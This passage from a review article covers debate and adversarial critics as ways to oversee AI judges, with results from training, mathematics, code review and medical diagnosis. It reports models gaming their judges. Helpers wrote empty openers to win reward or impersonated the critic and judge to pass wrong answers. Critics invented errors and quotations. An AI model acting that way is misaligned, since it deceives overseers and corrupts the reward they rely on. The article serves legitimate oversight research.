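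To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to begin with either a true or a false general belief, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then significantly raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%, and GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Debate helped some weaker models, so the title's claim about them is too broad.

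### Panels of judges

Combining several people's judgements helped more than having people discuss the debate. Carro and colleagues grouped participants' answers and took a majority vote, which was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident participants' answers counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both results come from reanalysing the same participants' answers, so they aren't independent evidence that debate works.

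In another condition, people read the debate and then discussed the question, and their accuracy stayed at about 62%. In a further condition, each person discussed the question with two models, and accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%.

People who had read a debate were more likely to be right if they were confident. Carro and colleagues pooled participants for this test and found that 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A system could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to another judge.

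Voting didn't significantly improve the accuracy of panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Requiring three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three that could disagree, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a judge in the majority. Minority judges that started with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than those that started with a wrong answer switched to the right one (17.7%), although the difference could be chance.

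Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. These judges also had different invented personalities, so the improvement may not come only from mixing models.

### Why people and models may respond differently

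The most likely explanation is that the models already knew many of the facts. A judge that is right at least 85% of the time without a debate has little to gain from one, and a persuasive case for the false statement can lower its accuracy. Khan and colleagues' results support this explanation. Neither their human judges nor their model judges could read the stories, and debate raised the accuracy of both by 28 points compared with judging without help.

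Implanting a false belief doesn't fully remove this difference. The model may still contain the right answer while it follows an instruction to take the opposite view. Carro and colleagues told their models to respond from the assigned perspective, but also to change position if the arguments were strong enough. A model that keeps its false answer may therefore be following the first instruction, unlike a person who remains unconvinced.

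Kenton and colleagues suggest that models may also be unfamiliar with judging debates, since their training mostly rewards them for answering questions directly. Nobody has tested this by training Carro and colleagues' judge on debates and repeating their comparison.

The gap in ability between debaters and judge may matter too, but it doesn't explain the results on its own. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to benefit from the debate, and that the small open models may have been too weak to assess the arguments. But GPT-5.2 was also close to the debaters in ability, and its accuracy rose.

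The kind of question may matter more. A judge can work through a disputed step of a program or compare a proposed rule with the example grids, as the successful judges in Elasky and colleagues' study did. Without a search tool, it can't check a claim about the history of supersonic flight this way, so it has to rely on its memory or on which side sounds more convincing. Carro and colleagues' debaters also had to defend assigned statements, so every debate had a capable advocate for the false one, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with a right answer.

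## Training a model against its own critic

Irving and colleagues wanted to use the judge's verdict as a training reward. Most later experiments didn't train the debaters, so they couldn't show what happens when a model learns from many thousands of verdicts by the same imperfect judge.

### How a helper finds the judge's errors

In RLAIF, any answer the judge accepts earns a reward, even a wrong one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that stopped solving problems during training and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted these openers even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

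A judge may have many such weaknesses, and a model in training will exploit only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which trick a model would adopt first by calculating each trick's exposure:

responses per training step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts.

With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 1% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. One that appears in 3% and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 4.6 times, so the model should learn the second trick first even though it fools the judge less often.

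In all 12 main training runs in which a model exploited its judge, the first trick the model adopted was the one with the highest exposure. That trick also had the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only six of those runs. In several runs, a trick with a higher acceptance rate later replaced it.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method reinforces attempts that do better than the others at the same problem, and on a hard problem an attempt that uses a trick may be the only one of eight to earn a reward. Lyu and colleagues used a small model and planted the tricks in its earlier training data. Without the planted data, the model used the tricks too rarely to learn them within 300 steps.

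### Opposite rewards for helper and critic

A critic can reduce the reward a helper gets from a trick by pointing the trick out to the judge. The helper will keep looking for new tricks, so the critic has to keep learning too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a way to keep the critic learning at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A program asks the judge for eight independent votes on whether the helper's final answer is right. The helper's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

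The table shows an invented case with two answers to the same problem.

| Helper's answer | Votes for it without a critic | Votes for it after a critique | Helper's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Without a critic, the right and wrong answers both receive a reward of 0.875, so training does not favour the right one. Adding a critic makes the right answer's reward 0.5 higher than the wrong answer's.

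The critic gets the most reward when it has a real error to expose, but it can also gain by misleading the judge. If it persuaded the judge to cast three fewer votes for the right answer, its reward for that answer would rise from 0.25 to 0.625. Neither reward depends on whether the answer is right.

### Adversarial training in 2024

Arnesen, Rein and Michael had already trained models to debate copies of themselves in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They used multiple-choice reading questions and assigned each debater an answer to defend. The training made the judge more accurate, but they didn't test whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

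Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained one OpenAI model to solve school math problems in two roles. The model was rewarded for right solutions in the helpful role and for wrong ones in the sneaky role. In both roles, the reward was higher if a smaller model, the verifier, rated the solution as convincing. In each round, they first used the answer key to train the verifier to judge whether earlier solutions were right, and then trained the larger model against the verifier.

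The verifier became harder to fool, and the errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful solutions and less accurate on the sneaky ones. Solutions that were easy for a small model to check were therefore also easier for people to check.

The helpful solutions were right less often than those of a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to be easy to check.

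Prover-verifier games have no critic, and training the verifier requires an answer key. Developers most need help from an AI judge on tasks that have no answer key.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues therefore used true answers only to measure the results. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both helper and critic, with the same weights but different prompts. Each role could reason privately before writing the text the judge would see. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed.

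The problems were similar to those in the AIME mathematics competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The helper started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

For each problem, the program randomly chose which role to train. To train the helper, it generated several solutions and one critique of each. To train the critic, it generated one solution and several critiques. Critiques lost reward if they exceeded the run's limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

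In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would keep only the helper's first answer after training. The critic is meant to make the reward more accurate, so users would never see a debate.

The table shows the highest accuracy that the helper reached on held-out problems during training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (ordinary RLAIF) | 72.6% |
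| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and training on true answers. The results come from three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the peak with the judge alone. They acknowledge this estimate is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

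### Why stability matters more than two points

More importantly, with the judge alone, the helper's accuracy fell after its peak even as its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

The figure of 72.6% assumes that training stops when accuracy peaks, which Kenton and colleagues could identify only because they had the true answers. A developer without those answers who relied on the reward would think the model was still improving and train it for too long. The practical advantage of debate is therefore probably larger than two points.

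To see whether the helper was exploiting the judge, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge accepts *A* right answers and *C* wrong ones, and rejects *B* right answers and *D* wrong ones, the coefficient is

(*AD* − *BC*) / √((*A* + *B*)(*C* + *D*)(*A* + *C*)(*B* + *D*)).

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

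Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge at first accepts 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Later it accepts 74 right ones and 20 wrong ones. The helper's average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.94 although the number of right answers hasn't changed, and the MCC has fallen from 0.73 to 0.34. In the experiment, the MCC declined steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

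Transcripts show how the helper fooled the judge when there was no critic. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The helper assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. Below its solution, the helper wrote comments in the names of the critic and the judge that approved its logic, and the real judge accepted the answer.

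Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of the helper's answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial. The helper trained against a critic didn't develop the impersonation habit, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

Tricks also transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the reward was based on true answers, the helper earned much more on its training problems than on held-out ones, but the gap was much smaller when a judge gave the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because one way of fooling the judge can work on almost any problem. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the helper's behaviour on many others.

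Slower training may account for some of debate's stability. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the helper's solutions. They don't report a run with the judge alone at the same slow pace. But slower training wouldn't obviously explain debate's higher peak.

### A weaker judge and dishonest instructions

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A critic still helped, but adding a rebuttal from the helper further improved both the judge's MCC and the helper's accuracy. With the rebuttal, the helper was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, apparently because a single critique already kept its verdicts reliable.

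In another test, the researchers instructed the helper to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training, it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. Its accuracy began much lower than usual but eventually reached a similar peak, because right answers earned more reward than wrong ones. This happened with and without a critic, but with a critic the peak was higher and the judge remained more reliable.

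In another test, both the helper and the critic were instructed to mislead the weakened judge. The helper's accuracy again recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge often accepted them. Kenton and colleagues call these tests mild because an instruction is probably easier to train away than a dishonest habit a model has already learned.

Simpler alternatives to debate did worse than ordinary RLAIF. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the helper learned to exploit the judge faster. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. In preliminary runs, using a critic that didn't learn alongside the helper gave results similar to or worse than using no critic.

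### What the critic learns

The critic did learn to find real errors. In one debate, the helper minimised an expression using a value that its variables could not reach. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that an equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root at that value. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

But the reward also taught the critic to object to almost every solution, even though its usual prompt told it to confirm correct ones and said that misleading the judge would be a failure. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The critic behaved the same way when prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

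Many of the critic's objections were nitpicks, such as asking whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. These sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. In another debate, the critic said a special case was contradictory when the helper had handled it correctly. The judge worked through the algebra and sided with the helper.

The weakened judge was easier to fool. The critic made up quotations from the helper's solution, falsely claimed that the helper had misread the problem, and used bold text and capitals for emphasis. When the helper could reply, it adopted the same style.

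Length was the most serious problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the helper's accuracy collapsed. If the critic always wins, right and wrong answers both receive no reward, so the helper has no signal to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer worked, although at 150 words it was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But a limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error that the judge needs to understand.

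Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle, though they admit that its exaggerated criticism doesn't inspire confidence. They compare it to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. If the critic attacks every solution as hard as it can, the helper has to write solutions that withstand attack. The argument holds only if the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

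Rewarding the critic for honesty is difficult. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues kept the helper fixed and trained the critic using true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When its reward depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

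Another option is to give the critic less opportunity to persuade. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one requirement that the answer probably violates, and an external validator checks whether it does. This helps only if a reliable validator exists. Carro and colleagues note that panels of different judges might also reduce the risk, since a trick that fools one judge may not fool the others. They still consider judge exploitation unsolved.

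### Better answers from a misled judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as both helper and critic. The helper's accuracy rose, and with a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, it rose more than when the helper argued unopposed. But the judge's verdicts became much less accurate. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. When it had two turns, it sometimes called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, when the helper could no longer reply.

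A helper can improve even when the critic makes the judge less accurate, because the helper's training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge alone accepts 95% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic reduces these rates to 50% and 10%. If 90% of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 88% to 54%. Yet if each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the expected advantage of a right answer over a wrong one doubles, from 0.20 to 0.40.

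Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to how difficult the problems were. Wells and colleagues used the MATH dataset, which their model could already mostly solve, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The judge could also assess most solutions correctly from the start, at least when the judge was the same Qwen model. When most solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real errors to find and more incentive to invent them.

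The length limit on critiques may also matter. A critique of 768 tokens can be several times as long as the 50 to 150 words that Google DeepMind allowed, and longer critiques let the critic win in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs. The strength of the judge affected how fast the decline happened. When Qwen judged its own debates, it also began to reject more right answers, but more gradually than Llama did. These explanations remain uncertain because nobody has varied the problems, the judge and the length limit separately. Wells and colleagues also reported results from only one random seed.

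### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to compare forms of debate that takes less. Their method, best-of-N, samples many answers from an unchanged model and selects the one that the judge scores highest. This imitates the effect of training the model to score highly with the judge.

For each question, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This cost about $500 per question. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was right. To imitate a better critic, the researchers gave more weight to critiques that lowered this probability. They then gave more weight to solutions that did well against those critiques. This let them vary the pressure on each role separately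 without generating new text.

The experiment used 28 difficult questions from three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (formal proofs in the language Lean). Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming questions, it raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, as in Google DeepMind's baseline. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where giving the model more room to think helped more than debate did.

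Choosing the critique most likely to persuade the judge from a set of ten, rather than using an ordinary one, made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three benchmarks. The researchers caution that their method is too noisy to detect small gains, and that a stronger critic may matter only once the helper has learned to get past an ordinary one.

A successful critique doesn't show that the critic reasoned correctly. In one example, a program used a wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For two points joined to a centre, the formula gives 6. One critic also calculated 6, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail in this case, but the true value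 is 5, because the first step reaches one outer point and getting from there to the other takes four more on average.

These results seem to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that a critic has to learn alongside the helper. The difference is probably that best-of-N applies much less pressure than training. It can only select from answers the original model already writes, and it chooses separately for each question. A helper in training can discover a trick, such as impersonating the judge, and use it on every problem. A fixed critic may be enough against a helper that has had little chance to adapt, but there is less reason to expect it to keep up over thousands of training steps.

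## Results in mathematics, code review and medicine

Developers have also put critics into systems that write mathematical proofs, review software and diagnose patients. These systems differ from a model working alone in other ways too, such as their prompts, tools and number of attempts. Isolating the critic's contribution requires an ablation, an experiment that removes the critic and keeps everything else the same. Most published tests instead compare the whole system with a simpler one.

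### Olympiad proofs

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a helper-critic loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad using only prompts, with no additional training. One model plays every role:

1. The model writes a proof. If it can't find a complete one, the prompt tells it to present only the partial results it can prove.
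2. The model reviews and improves its own proof.
3. The same model, now acting as verifier, checks the proof step by step and lists the problems in a bug report.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the bug report and deletes mistaken objections.
5. The model revises the proof using the report, and the program returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts the proof if it passes the verifier five times, and rejects it if serious problems persist.

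The verifier must not repair anything. It sorts problems into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a conclusion may be right but the proof doesn't establish it. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on the error but still checks any independent parts. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion holds and continues. A single report can therefore cover several faults.

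Requiring five passes makes it harder for a wrong proof to get through. Suppose the verifier misses a certain fatal error in 30% of its checks, independently each time. The proof then has a 0.2% chance of passing five checks (0.3⁵). But if the verifier objects to a sound proof in 10% of its checks, that proof has a 59% chance of passing all five (0.9⁵), which is why step 4 is useful. Repeating the check doesn't catch an error that the verifier overlooks every time.

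Huang and Yang's loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. As a baseline, they used results from MathArena, an independent evaluation project, which had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% that way, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. DeepSeekMath-V2 later also solved five of the problems, using a specially trained verifier.

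Huang and Yang attribute the difference to their pipeline, but the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's contribution, because the first two steps also differ from the baseline. Gemini almost always used its full allowance of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft, and step 2 gave it a second allowance. The proofs improved noticeably during that step, before the verifier had seen them. Stopping some runs after step 2 would have shown how much the verifier added.

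MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini on a 2025 competition for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone. This supports the pipeline as a whole, but again doesn't separate the effect of the verifier from that of the extra attempts.

Huang and Yang have no figures for the verifier's accuracy, but they report from long use that it seldom misses critical errors, and that passages it flags as critical errors almost always need some revision, even if the error is less serious. It also flags gaps that a mathematician would consider trivial.

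### Research mathematics

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar loop to research problems. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier checks it and a reviser corrects it. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia repeats this process using Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at length. Aletheia also searches the mathematical literature.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help, and a generalised version of another with human help. It also solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had answered but not yet published. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how many wrong proofs the verifier caught, how many it approved, or how Deep Think would have done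 with the same computation and no verifier.

Several later systems have kept the loop and added a memory. Rethlas combines a generator and a verifier with a search for known theorems, and can break a problem into smaller ones. In Danus, agents working in parallel share a collection of established facts, and a separate verifier reviews each fact before other agents can use it. Ansatz also stores plans and counterexamples. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that Danus and Ansatz accept these intermediate claims after review by a language model rather than a formal proof check. A shared memory also makes mistakes more harmful, because every agent may build on a false claim that the verifier has approved.

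*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another checks whether they are real. This check is an optional fourth step in Huang and Yang's pipeline, but OSVerify makes it a separate role.

### A critic for the code reviewer

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested a similar arrangement for software. The main agent writes code, and a reviewer lists bugs. A critic then checks whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer responds, and the two continue for up to five rounds. The main agent revises the code only after the review is settled, and then a new review begins. The loop ends when the reviewer and critic immediately agree that the code has no flaws.

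Qiu and Gill built this design one feature at a time, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout. The table shows results on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them hard. In MARS, an earlier method, three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their reports.

| Method | All problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Model criticises its own code | 77% | 35 of 57 |
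| One separate reviewer | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 43 of 57 |

Adding one or two reviewers made almost no difference, while Adversarial Review, which has a critic, solved about ten more problems than the version with one reviewer. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the critic. However, the single reviewer's report led to only one edit, whereas Adversarial Review can edit the code repeatedly, so some of the gain may come from the extra edits. Its lead over MARS is about five problems and could be due to chance.

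SWE-PRBench tests the reviews themselves, which removes the effect of repeated editing. Agents comment on 100 real changes to software projects, and GPT-5.2 compares their comments with those of human reviewers. A single reviewer achieved an F1 of 49.5. Adding the critic lowered it to 45.7, the worst result of the four methods tested.

Qiu and Gill call the cause false consensus. In one case, the critic raised a real bug that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. In another, the reviewer reported one real bug and several doubtful ones, and the critic accepted them all and added another speculative one. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. Like the conforming instances in peer debate, the critic gave up a sound objection for no good reason, but it also endorsed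 weak ones.

They then changed the prompts so that the critic has to accept the review, cite code that contradicts it, or raise a concern that it can't yet support with code. When the critic raises such a concern, the reviewer has to find code that confirms the reported bug, or drop the report if the code refutes it. F1 rose to 53.3, compared with 50.3 for two reviewers and 50.1 for MARS. They based the new prompts on failures in the same 100 code changes that they used for the final score, so the improvement may be smaller on other projects. The score also penalises valid comments that no human reviewer made.

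The third test used 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the instructions for Adversarial Review and ran the loop itself. It fixed 75.2% of the bugs, compared with 71.6% without a review and 72.6% with MARS. It fixed 18 more bugs than without a review but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the critic, because Qiu and Gill didn't test a version with only one reviewer or use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts.

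Two of the repairs show how the critic can help or harm. In the plotting library Matplotlib, clearing a graph erased its settings for which labels to hide. Claude Code, both without a review and with MARS, restored the settings afterwards and failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake, but the critic caught it, and the main agent changed the code that had erased the settings. In the astronomy library Astropy, the task was to add one option. The reviewer raised the question of what would happen if a user called another function separately, the critic didn't reject it as irrelevant, and the main agent made unnecessary changes that failed the tests.

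### False alarms at OpenAI

In code review, a person usually reads the criticism, so every false alarm takes up someone's time. OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its Codex models and runs it on every change that its engineers propose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. They want each comment to maximise

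P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose it takes a developer 5 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If fixing the bug now saves 20 minutes of later work, the comment is worth making only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the fix saves 90 minutes, the threshold falls to 15%. A comment that saves only 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

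Trębacz and colleagues say that a checker that supplies the reward in training should catch as many errors as possible, and that some false alarms are acceptable because no developer has to read them. Such a checker may also have information about the task that a reviewer of everyday code lacks. They therefore train the reviewer for developers as a separate task.

This reviewer can read the whole project and run programs, whereas most earlier attempts at code review showed the model only the change and perhaps some surrounding code. Giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, and training it for code review improved it further. The comparison measures the effect of tools and training on the reviewer, but not how much the reviewer improves the finished software.

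In everyday use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Developers respond to 46% of those comments by changing the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective when it checks code from the same underlying model. But the rates cover only problems that the reviewer reports, not bugs that both the writer and the reviewer miss.

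A developer may also follow a comment that is wrong or ignore one that is right. The delivery company DoorDash, which also puts precision before recall in its code reviewer, warns that acceptance rates and positive reactions can make a reviewer look more useful than it is. The company tests its own by replaying old code changes and checking whether the reviewer finds real problems that a developer could act on.

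Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes now need bug fixes later, but give no figures. They warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

### A panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses a critic in medical diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how one language model plays five doctors:

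- Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates the ranking after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper tests that would give the same information.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

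The panel starts with a short description of the patient. After each discussion, it can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. Another model, the gatekeeper, has the complete case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it.

In one published transcript, the panel's leading diagnosis for a woman with breathlessness and swelling was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. Dr. Challenger noted that bone damage would point to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of certain immune cells, but agreed to start with a cheap blood test. The result was normal, and the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease from second to first on its list. Because the disease was already second, the model might have made the same change without a challenger.

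Microsoft published newer results in the journal *Science* in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the physicians worked alone, whereas specialists or whole teams would usually handle cases as hard as the first set.

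The comparison with physicians doesn't show what the panel contributes, because the underlying model may outperform physicians even without the panel. For the very hard cases, the table compares each model working alone with the same model playing the panel. The figures for o3 come from Nori and colleagues, and the others from UA.News and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

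| Model | Alone | With panel | Cost of tests per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% | $7,850 alone, $4,735 with panel |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | $8,400 alone, about $5,400 with panel |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | slightly lower with panel |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | – |

Most of GPT-5's lead over the physicians therefore comes from the model itself. The panel added about four points and saved about $3,000 in tests. For o3, the gain was not statistically significant, but the reduction in cost was. On the emergency cases, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both scored about 85% with or without the panel. A Microsoft spokesperson told reporters that gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible accuracy, according to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026).

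These comparisons add all five roles at once and replace a very short prompt with detailed instructions, so they don't isolate Dr. Challenger's effect. Nori and colleagues varied the budget, the panel's access to tests and the number of panels, but kept the challenger. A panel with the other four roles would be the right baseline.

The evidence for the challenger comes from reading individual cases. Nori and colleagues found that the panel often looked for evidence against its first idea, while o3 alone tended to stick with its own. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disease. The panel connected the symptoms with a past stomach operation and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

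Such cases aren't always evidence for the challenger specifically. In another, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel identified this for $795, while o3 spent $3,431 and reached the wrong diagnosis. But Dr. Hypothesis first suggested that the patient had been exposed to a poison in the hospital, so keeping a list of alternatives may matter as much as having someone challenge the leading diagnosis.

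### The cost of checking a criticism

These fields differ in how cheaply someone can find out whether an objection is right.

| Objection | How to check it | Main cost | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof contains an invalid step | Run a proof checker | Writing the proof in a formal language | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| A proof in ordinary language has a gap | Ask a mathematician or another model | Expert time or more model calls | Errors that the reviewers share |
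| A program gives a wrong result | Run a test | Writing a suitable test | Inputs that no test covers |
| A code change is unnecessary or badly designed | Ask a developer | The developer's attention | Problems that appear only later |
| A diagnosis overlooks another disease | Order a test or follow the patient's progress | Money, discomfort and waiting | Illnesses that the test fails to detect |

OpenAI's formula helps explain why the fields need different critics. Suppose each objection has a 10% chance of being right. If an objection names an input that should make a program fail, the system can run the program on that input and drop the objection if the program doesn't fail. A developer who had to investigate ten such objections by hand would waste time on about nine. In medicine, pursuing ten objections could mean ten more tests. A critic can therefore raise more doubtful objections when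 an automatic check can filter them before a person has to act.

A formal proof checker gives the strongest guarantee, but preparing a proof for it can be a large project. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof about the physics of charged particles, and Claude Code did much of the work of translating it into about 10,000 lines of the formal language Lean. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each inference, then guaranteed that the proof was correct, which neither model could do. With such a checker, a critic is still useful for finding promising repairs, but nobody has to rely on its verdict.

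Medicine is the hardest of these fields to check, and the simulation leaves out some of the difficulty. If the case file lacks a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one that fits the case. It did this for the blood test that changed the panel's leading diagnosis to Erdheim-Chester disease. The gatekeeper also has access to the correct diagnosis, but physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found none that gave it away and only eight that might be problematic. In a real hospital, results can be delayed or misleading, and some patients never receive a definite diagnosis. The very hard cases also included no healthy patients, so they can't show how often a challenger would lead to unnecessary tests.

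### Extra computation and delay

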